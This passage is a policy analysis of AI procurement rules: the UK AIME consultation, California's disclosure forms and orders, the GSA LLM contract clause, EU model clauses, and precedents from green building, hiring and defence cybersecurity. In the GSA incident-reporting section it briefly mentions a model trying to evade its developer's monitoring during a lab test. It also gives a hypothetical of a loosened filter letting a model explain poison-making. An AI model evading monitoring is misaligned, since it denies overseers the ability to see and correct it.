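DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) summarises the 65 responses, which came from businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, academics and lawyers. An "overwhelming majority" agreed that building the tool into procurement would give companies a strong incentive to adopt good practice. Most also accepted that it could harm competition. The respondents chose to take part and were giving opinions about a rule that did not exist yet, so their answers are better evidence of likely objections than of likely effects.

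One objection was that the questionnaire set a single standard for everyone. The law firm Cripps gathered views for its response from a group whose members generally liked the idea of using AIME in procurement. But one member called it "a rather blunt approach" because it treated high-risk and low-risk AI systems alike, and didn't distinguish companies that developed a system from those that merely used one. The group also wondered how much weight AIME would carry in a tender. Sensibly, that would depend on the risk, but in the group's experience government buyers never tailored their requirements this way.

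The burden on small firms was a more general worry. CGI, a professional body for governance specialists, thought the tool would encourage responsible practice but put small and medium-sized firms at a disadvantage unless DSIT simplified it or offered help. A small firm may face much the same £60,000 cost as a large one but have only £100,000 of margin at stake. Even if it is 90% sure that scoring will follow, and compliance would raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, its expected gain under the investment rule is only £18,000, so it would probably stop bidding for that kind of contract.

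Respondents also doubted the answers. A company that rates itself is tempted to inflate the rating when a contract depends on it, and members of the Cripps group expected some companies to do the minimum or answer inaccurately. Respondents to DSIT wanted some form of audit. An audit would make the answers more credible but raise costs, especially for small firms. I don't think any version of the tool could have fully resolved both complaints.

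Respondents suggested easing the burden by phasing in the requirement and adapting it to company size or contract value. Phasing is sensible, but contract value is a poor guide to risk because a tool bought on a cheap subscription can give thousands of people wrong advice about their benefits. It would be better to base the requirement on how much harm an error could do, and to keep the evidence inexpensive to produce, for instance by having the buyer run the test. Participants in the workshop behind techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) saw progress towards certifying products rather than organisations. A small firm with one product might find that easier, although a certificate would go out of date when the underlying model changed.

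In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish AIME, so the tool would not become a procurement requirement either. DSIT had concluded that AIME's scope was too broad, and planned simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. The UK never tested whether a narrower version would have worked as a procurement requirement.

### California: from a form to a possible certificate

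California began by requiring bidders to return a "disclosure and factsheet" on generative AI, form STD 1000, with their bids. The Department of General Services introduced the form in March 2024 in its *Initial Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)*, and state departments had until the end of April to put the new procedures in place.

The rules became stricter that July. Under the California Department of General Services' *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)* (2024), the state would disqualify a bidder that failed to submit the form, though buyers could allow some time to supply a missing one. The requirement also covered physical goods such as networked printers and refrigerators with software in them, but not staplers or hammers.

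The state could also reject a bid that posed an "unacceptable level of risk", so a bidder's answers could lose it the contract but could hardly help it win. The buyer sent only the proposed winner's form to the department's chief information officer, who assessed the risk. The buyer had already picked that company on other grounds, so a rival with far better safeguards got no credit for them unless the state rejected the winner. The guidance did not define an unacceptable level of risk, so bidders could not tell from it how much risk would get a bid rejected.

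In February 2025 the state retired the form, and the California Department of General Services' *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)* (2025) moved the duty to disclose into standard tender wording and contract terms. According to the department's *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025), the change added a material impact test and made the bidder responsible for notifying the state. A bidder must now do so if it will deliver generative AI, or if its use of AI "materially impacts" a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. The department's *Solicitations* page says that failure to report "may" lead to disqualification, where the 2024 wording was "will".

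This spares a lot of suppliers from reporting trivial uses. But it also leaves each bidder to judge at first whether its own use is important enough to mention, and the state no longer gets the same set of answers from everyone, which it would need to compare bidders' answers. At least one department, the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, still put the disclosure question to bidders on its own form, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (October 2025).

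Governor Gavin Newsom addressed vendor standards again in California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on 30 March. He gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications that the state "may" build into its contracting. Companies would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards on illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, on harmful bias, and on violations of civil rights and civil liberties. The departments could add other subjects. The list does not include tests for dangerous capabilities or any independent check of what companies attest.

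Lawyers read the order very differently. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026), published eleven days after the signing, said in its headline that the order was "imposing" certification requirements on state contractors. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called the order "legally modest" because it asked only for recommendations. The second reading is closer to the text. Another law firm's commentary, on Mondaq, adds that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts. A supplier that relied on the headline would have overestimated the chance of a requirement soon.

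The deadline for the recommendations was 28 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Publishes Executive Order On AI* (2026). The state does not appear to have published a certification since. NationGraph, a data vendor, claims in *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* (2026) that the departments have set certification standards, and that this led public bodies in California to issue nine AI tenders in 30 days, about three times the usual number. This is doubtful because the order required recommendations to the governor, not published standards, and it is addressed to state agencies, while the buyers NationGraph names are all local bodies, such as the San Diego police. NationGraph also counted 17 tenders in July 2025, long before the order.

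A later order from Newsom, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) of 18 September, mentions the March order but reports no certification resulting from it. It focuses on independent checks of AI developers, which California is pursuing through legislation. Nine days earlier, Newsom had signed one law creating a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations" and another that will require AI auditors to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires a company to get an audit to do business in California.

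The new laws could still help a state department that wants third-party evidence in a marking scale, because it could ask for a report from a credentialed organisation without having to judge the auditor itself. The report's value will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom's expert panel has suggested that state officials might assign the auditors instead. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the credential, so a buyer that wants an independent check before then has to decide for itself which auditors to trust.

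## Which safety duties can a contract impose after the award?

A tender score describes the product a supplier offered at the time, but an AI product can change after the award. A benefits assistant could pass an accuracy test in March and run on a different model by June. The city can't reopen the tender then, so its protection depends on what the supplier promised in the contract.

If the city bought from a reseller, the reseller can promise to report changes and incidents, but it often learns of them from the developer, which may have promised to report much less to the reseller.

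Contract duties also differ in whom they protect. A ban on training models with claimants' records protects the city and its residents, but not a stranger whom a fraudster deceives using the same model. Some terms in the GSA clause of 28 September 2026 could reduce danger to outsiders, but most of the clause concerns the government's data.

### How the GSA clause changed

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March. GSA gave contractors two weeks to comment and then extended the deadline to 3 April. On 17 June it published a second draft under a narrower title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", and took comments until 3 August. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the versions in detail. The main changes were these:

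| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When it applies** | Any contract for AI capabilities | A large language model (LLM) will process government data | An LLM is a material feature of the purchase, and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| **Foreign technology** | Ban on AI components that non-US entities make or control | No outright ban | Contractors must use US systems as far as possible and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
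| **Other suppliers** | The contractor answers for its vendors' compliance | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

The March draft would also have given the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose, which GSA narrowed in June.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and several resemble changes in the final text. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a clause triggered whenever an LLM "processed" government data would reach too many contracts, and the final test is narrower. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and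 the final rule on subcontractors does roughly that. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line list of changes, so it is hard to tell which comments led to which revisions.

GSA also retreated on political neutrality. The June draft required contractors to ensure that the model was a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that firms building on someone else's model can't guarantee this. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity in factual answers, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. A reseller can do some of this by writing better instructions for the model and giving it a reliable database, but can't retrain it.

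Other objections had less effect. TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, complained that the March draft overrode commercial terms and would force companies to change their licences with their suppliers. The final clause still takes precedence over a contractor's terms of service. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, wanted a phased start, but new tenders had to include the clause starting three weeks after GSA issued it. Palantir asked GSA to drop the rule.

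### Its legal form and reach

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own acquisition regulation for a whole category of contracts before it completes formal rulemaking. FedScoop describes the clause as effectively policy until GSA withdraws it or adds it to the regulation. Formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment, but GSA has not set dates. The clause binds contractors as soon as they sign a contract containing it, but those that have to renegotiate their supply agreements might reasonably hesitate to spend much on terms that could change again.

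The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA tenders and the resulting contracts. Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage federal contracts, may also add it to existing contracts. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Wiley, GSA planned to include the clause in a 6 November update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-approved commercial suppliers.

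Other agencies can write their own terms. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes model contract language on truthfulness and ideological neutrality that the Defense Department issued in October. Contractors would have 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that appears to break those principles. Defense officials may adapt the language to the risk and complexity of a purchase.

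Suppose a US agency buys a benefits assistant much like the English city's, from a reseller that built it on a developer's LLM. If GSA's rules govern the purchase, the GSA clause applies, because the agency wants the LLM's functions and claimants' details will go into it. The clause normally does not apply if the agency instead hires a firm to run a call centre and the firm uses an LLM only to plan its staff rotas, or if the LLM is incidental to a commercial product. The contracting officer can decide otherwise in both cases.

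The exception for incidental features could cause disputes. The clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI built in, but a supplier might argue that the AI in its word processor is incidental. An agency whose contract lacks the clause might not be told when a supplier adds AI to a product already in use.

### Notice of changes

The clause has several deadlines, which the table below takes from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop.

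| Event | When the contractor must tell the agency |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 calendar days beforehand |
| The model's provider retires a model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| A material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance or truthfulness | Within 7 calendar days |
| A material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of actual knowledge |
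| An incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates until it is resolved |

With a month's warning, the agency can rerun its test questions on the new model before claimants use it, if the reseller can give it access in time. If the assistant used to identify 90% of the households entitled to a payment and the new version identifies only 70%, the agency can warn caseworkers or stop using the product. The notice is of little use if the agency has no test questions or no staff to run them.

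A reseller can easily give 30 days' notice of its own decision to switch models, but not if the developer replaces the model with only a week's warning. For retired models, GSA addressed this by starting the notice period when the provider gives notice. The contractor must then use its best efforts to provide the successor model. For other changes, a reseller would be wise to get a matching notice period from the developer, or to use a fixed version of the model if the developer offers one.

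The seven-day notice is the duty most relevant to people outside the contract. Suppose a developer loosens a filter because its model refuses too many harmless questions about medicines, and the model also becomes more willing to explain how to make a poison. The reseller sells a benefits assistant and has no reason to test for that, so it would probably find out only if the developer told it. The agency would then know, but the clause does not require anyone to notify the public.

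It is also odd that replacing a model requires a month's advance notice while weakening its safeguards requires only a report within a week, possibly because developers plan replacements but may discover a loss of safety only after an update. A buyer writing its own clause could require advance notice of any planned reduction in safeguards and a prompt report of any accidental one.

The parties could also disagree about which changes are "material." Developers adjust their models often, and few resellers would want to send a notice for every small change. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to make the June draft's rule on material changes less absolute. A buyer could reduce the uncertainty by attaching its own test to the contract and defining a material change as, for example, a fall of three percentage points in the share of correct answers. The reseller could measure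 that fall without the developer's help.

### Incident reports

The June draft would have required contractors to report any incident affecting a supply-chain company that handled government data, even if the incident didn't affect that data. The final clause covers incidents that affect an LLM used for the contract and may compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The contractor must also preserve evidence for 90 days. If the system is authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, the contractor can largely reuse the reports it already files, as long as the contracting officer gets them at the same time.

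By narrowing the duty, GSA spared agencies many irrelevant alerts. But the narrower duty is about data security, and a model can do harm without leaking anything. If criminals use the same model through another customer's account to write malware, the benefits agency's records are unaffected and the reseller doesn't have to report the misuse. The duty also wouldn't clearly cover a laboratory test in which the model tried to evade its developer's monitoring, though an agency planning to let the model act on its own would want to know about it.

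The developer or the company that hosts the model will often discover an incident before the reseller does. The 72 hours run from actual knowledge of a violation of the clause but from discovery of a security incident, and a reseller and an agency could disagree about whose discovery counts. If the developer finds a leak on Monday and tells the reseller on Friday, the agency may get its report on Saturday and still consider it late. The reseller can protect itself by requiring the developer to report within 24 hours, if the developer agrees.

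A buyer that wants to hear about danger to others would need a separate reporting duty. That duty might require a report when the developer confirms serious misuse of the model or finds that a safeguard has failed, even if the buyer's data is safe. Resellers could pass on what the developer publishes or tells its customers, but could hardly promise to know more.

### Records, tests and the right to stop

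Under the final clause, the model must give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability" for the use it is buying. If the system works through intermediate steps, such as reasoning, searching a database or acting as an agent, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the summary must be available in the user interface, if there is one, and through a documented programming interface, which must also provide an audit trail for administrators.

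The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, which makes the duty much easier for a reseller to meet. A reseller can record what its own software does, even if, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had objected, firms integrating a model can't force its provider to disclose intermediate steps. If the assistant tells a claimant the wrong amount, the record might show that the assistant retrieved last year's benefit rules. If the assistant retrieved the right rules and misread them, the record shows where the mistake happened but probably not why.

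The same kind of record can help protect outsiders when the model acts as an agent. If an assistant can send emails or change files, staff can use a log of its actions to find out whom it contacted and stop it from contacting them again. But someone has to check the log, and staff have to be able to intervene while the agent is still running.

The government also reserves the right to run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". This right depends mostly on the agency's own work, unlike a promise about the developer's conduct. The agency can ask the assistant 200 benefits questions each month and compare the results, even if the reseller knows nothing about how the developer trained the model. It could also test safety by trying to extract another claimant's records. Few benefits agencies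 could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and questioning a finished product reveals only part of what the model can do.

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could let officials label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with its supplier (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The contract would be clearer if the government listed the tests beforehand, as it would have to do with award criteria in a UK tender. Keeping a test secret prevents a supplier from tuning its product to the questions, but the buyer can publish the type of test and keep only the questions private.

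If a test goes badly, the agency can suspend use of the model. The June draft allowed suspension until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed performance problems, while the final clause allows it at any time. The reseller can comply without the developer's help by switching off the agency's access. This protects claimants from further wrong answers but doesn't affect the model's other users.

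Suspending a service is only practical if the agency can manage without it. A benefits office that no longer has enough caseworkers may keep using a faulty assistant because claimants would otherwise get no answer. The clause helps a little by requiring contractors to support the export of government data in open or standard formats, so that another supplier can take over. If the government ends a contract for cause, the clause also caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, so the agency could recover at most $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

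### The ban on training with government data

The contractor may not use government data to train, fine-tune or improve models for other customers or purposes unless the contract expressly authorises it. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) adds that the contractor may not sell the data or use it for advertising. The contractor must keep the data logically separate from other customers' data. When the contract ends, it must delete the data and any government-specific developments, including fine-tuned model weights, caches and backups, and document the deletion.

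The final clause also covers some information about how the government uses the model. For instance, a sudden rise in questions about one benefit could reveal that an agency is preparing to change it. At GSA's July listening session, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed three questions for deciding when such records deserve protection: would the record exist without government use, does it reveal how the government operates, and could many records together reveal this even if no single record does? The final definition of "government usage context" is close to her proposal.

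A reseller can keep its own systems from training on claimants' messages, but if the messages pass through the developer's servers, it needs a promise from the developer too. Even with that promise, neither the reseller nor the agency can easily check what went into a later model. They would have to rely on the developer's word, an audit or restrictions on where the data goes. The clause generally limits data to agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services unless the contracting officer consents in writing, and compliance with that limit is easier to check than a promise about training.

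### When the developer has not signed

The final clause passes duties on to subcontractors (known as "flow-down") that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI system, to the extent that they handle government data. The main contractor must use its best efforts to vet these subcontractors, and can use their signed statements and existing security certificates or audits to show compliance.

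Whether these duties reach the developer depends on where the model runs. If claimants' questions go to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the reseller has to pass the duties on to it. If the reseller downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may never see the data, in which case it has no duties under the clause. The reseller can still control the version, keep logs and report incidents. The agency is better off in one respect, because the developer can't change the downloaded copy. But no party to the contract can answer for how the developer tested the model before releasing it.

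The Business Software Alliance (2026) objected to the June draft because most of its duties concerned measures that only the model's developer controls. GSA addressed part of that complaint by tying flow-down to data, which makes sense for a clause about data security. But this approach is a weaker way to make models safer than the June draft, which had a separate clause for developers. The final text still mentions the four supply-chain roles from June but no longer defines them, and Mondaq finds it unclear whether GSA will issue new companion clauses.

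GSA and its critics also disagreed about open models. Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with concerns about the June draft, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The final clause doesn't require contractors to pass the terms on foreign origin and control down to the makers of open-source components or of fully open models, whose data and code are public as well as their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The exemption doesn't cover models with only their weights public. PSC had called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of such models, who may not know which contractors use their work.

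The clause overrides conflicting terms between the contractor and the government, such as a click-through agreement that allows changes without notice. But it can't change the agreement between a reseller and a developer that never accepted the clause. If that agreement lets the developer change the model without notice, the reseller may be unable to keep its promise to the agency. The agency can hold the reseller responsible for the breach, but a small reseller may not be able to pay for the damage or persuade the developer to behave differently.

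An agency can avoid some of this by buying directly from the developer, as GSA's agreement with OpenAI allows. GSA also expanded its agreement with Anthropic in late October, and ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reports that eligible governments can buy Claude directly, through resellers or from cloud providers. A developer that signs the clause itself can give notice of its own changes and keep its promises about training. An agency that buys the same model through a cloud provider should check which company has accepted each duty.

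### The EU's model clauses

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, give more attention to the people a system might harm. A community of practice supported by the European Commission developed them for public buyers. The version for high-risk systems follows the EU AI Act's requirements for them, and a lighter version is for other AI. Both are voluntary, and a buyer who uses either has to attach it to a main contract that covers matters such as payment and liability.

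In the high-risk version, the supplier promises to maintain a risk management system for the whole life of the product. The supplier has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test whether the measures work. This duty is broader than reporting a data breach. A system that helps officials decide eligibility for benefits counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so a buyer could expect its supplier to consider wrongful refusals and discrimination even when every claimant's record is secure. An assistant that only explains the rules might fall outside the high-risk category, and the city would then have to decide whether to use the stricter clauses anyway.

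The supplier also has to provide technical documentation and instructions, keep logs and allow human oversight. The buyer can have the supplier audited to check compliance. An audit can go further than the automated assessments in the GSA clause because the auditor may examine the supplier's documents and processes as well as the product's answers. An audit costs more, and an ordinary buyer would probably hire someone to do it.

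A reseller can manage the risks of its own product but, like many of the vendors that filled in FactSheets, it can't supply training records it has never seen. An auditor couldn't see those records either unless the developer had agreed to cooperate. The risk management duty is also tied to the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, so it gives a benefits office little say over how a frontier developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities or decides to release them.

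Sanchez-Graells, the critic of the UK's disclosure questions, also argues more broadly that regulating AI through contracts gives public buyers a regulator's job that many lack the skills to do, and that suppliers can end up setting the standards they have to meet. The EU clauses are vulnerable to this because they leave much of the detail to the parties. If the city doesn't know what accuracy to demand, it may copy the supplier's own figure into the annex, which the supplier can easily meet.

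The English city can borrow from either text through the special terms of its G-Cloud order. It could start with terms that a reseller can meet without the developer, such as a monthly accuracy test, a log of the assistant's actions and a right to suspend the service. Notice of model changes and a ban on training depend on the developer, so before signing, the city should ask to see the matching promises in the reseller's agreement with the developer. If a promise is missing, the city can ask the reseller to get it, buy from a supplier that has it, or accept the risk and keep sensitive records out of the assistant.

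## Have staged requirements changed suppliers in other fields?

The GSA clause took effect only in October 2026, and no one appears to have measured how unscored AI questions affected suppliers. Researchers know more about purchasing rules in older fields such as construction and hiring, where they have years of records. The two best studies examine rules that were compulsory from the start, so they are better evidence that public buyers can change companies than that starting with a questionnaire helps. The evidence from programmes that did start with self-assessment, such as the one for US defence cybersecurity, is much weaker.

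### Green building in California

By 2008, 40 Californian cities had adopted a green building policy. Most required the city's own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, nearly always LEED, the rating scheme of the non-profit US Green Building Council. A building earns points for design features and environmental performance, and the council certifies it at one of four levels. Private developers could usually ignore these policies. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) asked whether developers adopted LEED faster anyway.

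Simply comparing cities with and without a policy would be misleading, because the cities that adopted policies were larger, richer and greener, and developers there might have chosen LEED anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched them with cities that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a rough measure of residents' environmental preferences. They excluded California's four largest cities, which had no good match, and cities that also imposed green rules on private builders. The matched sample had 26 cities with a policy and 180 without. The two groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations, which were not used in the matching.

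For each year a policy was in place, a city had 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED than the matched cities. That is a large difference, because the average was 7.4 registrations per city over all eight years of data. Registrations of the cities' own buildings rose by only 0.56 a year, so the private increase was almost four times as large. About 9 more local architects, contractors and other professionals also passed the LEED exam each year, although that estimate is less certain.

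The effect also appeared in neighbouring cities that had no policy. Simcoe and Toffel compared 80 of these neighbours with 291 matched cities and found 0.15 more private registrations a year, about 12% above the average. This helps rule out the possibility that permit offices in the adopting cities caused the effect by favouring green projects, because those offices had no authority over buildings in neighbouring cities.

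Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Developers were slow to plan LEED buildings because few architects knew the standard, and architects had little reason to learn it until developers asked for it. A city that needed LEED buildings of its own gave architects some guaranteed work. If the policies had only advertised LEED, their effect should have been larger where residents cared more about the environment, but it wasn't. They did not test this explanation directly, but they did test whether each side responds to the other. For example, policies in distant cities could raise the number of trained professionals in an area without giving its developers any other reason to choose LEED, and developers in such areas registered more LEED buildings.

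The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel follow the same cities over time. Private registrations still grew faster after a city adopted a policy, but the result was not statistically significant. The result for neighbouring cities, a larger group, was significant, but professionals there had already been taking the LEED exam at a higher rate before the policies took effect. They may have heard the public debate and prepared early, as the investment rule would predict when suppliers believe a requirement is coming. Or these cities may already have been different in some way that the matching missed.

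Developers seem to have changed what they built rather than just filling in more forms, but the environmental gain is less certain. Registration only declares an intention to certify, but certification requires changes to the building, and Simcoe and Toffel cite anecdotal evidence that few registered buildings fail to get certified. However, a developer can earn points for bike racks as well as for cleaning up polluted land, and LEED rewards design more than measured energy use. In one study, 121 certified buildings used 25–30% less energy than comparable ones, but their owners had volunteered the data.

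Conditions were unusually good. Nine in ten of the purchasing rules named the same standard, so an architect who learned it for one city could use it in the next. The council charged about $2,500 a project, and the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical one, but certified buildings rented for 3–5% more. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where the government buys little, where suppliers gain few direct benefits or where the standard is already mature. They also point out that with a sharp pass mark, suppliers who would have done better may settle just above it.

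### Hiring by US federal contractors

Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required federal contractors to take active steps against discrimination in hiring. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a plan for each of its workplaces, including those that did no work for the government. The plan compared how many minority workers and women held each type of job with how many nearby were qualified for it, and set goals and timetables for closing any gap. The order required a "good faith" effort, so a company could miss a goal without breaking the rule.

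Companies regularly gain and lose government contracts, so Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, could use records from 1978 to 2004 to compare workplaces before and after the order applied to them. Five years after a workplace first came under the order, the order had raised the black share of its employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Miller notes that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole US workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between black and white Americans in that period.

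The black share kept rising after a company stopped being a contractor, by a further 0.8 points in five years. Miller found little support for the explanation that companies hoped to win another contract and didn't want to start over. Former contractors that later won another contract had changed no more than those that didn't, and a higher black share did not predict which companies would become contractors in the first place.

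Miller suggests that companies had invested in better ways to find and judge applicants. They might have trained their personnel staff, developed job tests or built relationships with schools and employment agencies. Once a company has paid for these, it has little reason to stop using them. Miller calls his evidence for this suggestive, and he can't rule out other explanations, such as employers correcting mistaken beliefs about black workers.

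These changes in who worked for the company show that the order did more than produce plans, at least in Miller's data. But the plans alone can't have been enough, because they also had to cover women, and Miller found that the order had very little effect on women's employment. Jonathan Leonard, an earlier researcher, thought this might be because officials had concentrated on minority hiring when they enforced the order.

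Other researchers have found much less. Estimates in Fidan Kurtulus's 2016 study implied an immediate increase of under 0.1 points for black men and women together, which disappeared as early as four years after a company became a contractor. Miller replies that earlier studies compared contractors with non-contractors, which would hide a lasting effect because many of the non-contractors had once been contractors and still hired differently as a result.

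A later Census Bureau working paper, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, presents a stronger challenge to Miller's findings. It follows his method with data from 2000 to 2014 and reports no effect on employment or hiring for any minority group. Both results could be right, since most of Miller's data is older and the order may have worked for decades before it stopped working.

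Weak checking is one possible reason. Even in 2004, a busy year for reviews, the Labor Department reviewed only 6,529 workplaces, about 1% of those under the order. But checking can't be the whole explanation, because Miller found substantial effects after the Reagan administration cut the enforcement budget in the early 1980s. Perhaps by 2000 most large employers had already adopted the practices the order encouraged, whether or not they had contracts.

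The requirement was temporary only for the individual companies that left the programme. The order stayed in force for everyone else, so Miller's results don't show what happens when the government abolishes a requirement altogether. Two other economists, Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal, studied police departments that courts had ordered to hire by racial quota. They found that the black share of officers stopped growing once the orders ended, but did not fall.

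### Defence cybersecurity: from a signature to a certificate

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, has tried to move its suppliers from self-attestation to third-party assessment. Its contractors hold large amounts of "controlled unclassified information", such as engineering drawings, which isn't secret but would help an adversary. Their contracts require them to protect it under the NIST SP 800-171 standard, but for years the department mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied.

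In a 2019 audit, the US Department of Defense's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls. The Cyber AB's *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* dismisses self-assessment as something the defence industry has tried without success. The Cyber AB has an interest in this claim because it accredits the assessors who would replace self-assessment, but the audit's findings support it.

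A recent case illustrates how a false answer can go unnoticed. In November 2026 the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of false statements. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies lacked required security plans for long periods between 2018 and 2024, submitted inaccurate self-assessments, and stored sensitive documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the rules. The government did not claim that anyone had stolen data. A contractor that signs a false statement does run a financial risk, but in this case the alleged failures began almost nine years before the settlement.

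Companies can also misjudge their own compliance without lying. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two industry surveys by security vendors, in which contractors had grown more confident about their compliance while their ability to prove it lagged.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It published a first version in 2020 and announced a simpler one in 2021. The rule establishing the current programme became final in October 2024, and the rule for putting it into contracts followed in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The department planned four phases over three years. In Phase 1, contractors would assess themselves. Phase 2, due to begin on 10 November 2026, would introduce assessments by accredited outside organisations, required every three years.

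The department expected about 37% of its suppliers to need this middle level of certification, known as Level 2. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains that 35% of all suppliers would need an outside assessment and only 2% could assess themselves. A subcontractor with controlled information would also need an outside assessment if the main contractor did.

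### Why the second phase stopped

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended Phase 2, four months before it was due to start. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cites "prohibitive compliance costs" and claims that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors still have to assess themselves and protect the data, and the government can carry out selected assessments of its own. On 3 September, the department made the pause binding on contracting officers by telling them to remove third-party assessments from open tenders and existing contracts.

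Cost was a problem. The Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small firm $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The head of a company with five employees told a House subcommittee that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any fixes.

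The two government estimates differ by only about a third. If they are roughly comparable, most of the money goes on securing and documenting a company's systems, not on the outside assessor. Existing contracts already required much of that work, so some of what small firms describe as the price of certification may be the price of work they had claimed to do but hadn't done. A company of five may still struggle to afford it, but removing the assessor won't solve that problem unless companies go back to skipping the work.

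There were also too few assessors. The programme had about 100 but needed thousands, according to experts cited in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026). A contractor could therefore meet every requirement and still miss a tender because no assessor had time to check its work. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" when she announced the suspension, MeriTalk reported.

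Davies also had a more basic complaint. After the department had reviewed more than 1,100 responses from industry, she said that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment only records a company's position on one day. She added that CMMC did not explain how to protect a manufacturing line, even though many defence suppliers are manufacturers. More than half of the respondents wanted the department to pause CMMC and reform it to some degree. This is unsurprising, since companies would have to pay to comply, but they could still be right.

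The task force reviewing the programme has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in place when the House subcommittee met on 18 November, eight days after Phase 2 was due to begin.

### What defence contractors did next

The suspension removed the deadline but left the security duties in place, so it was a kind of natural experiment. If contractors had been working only towards the certificate, many should have stopped.

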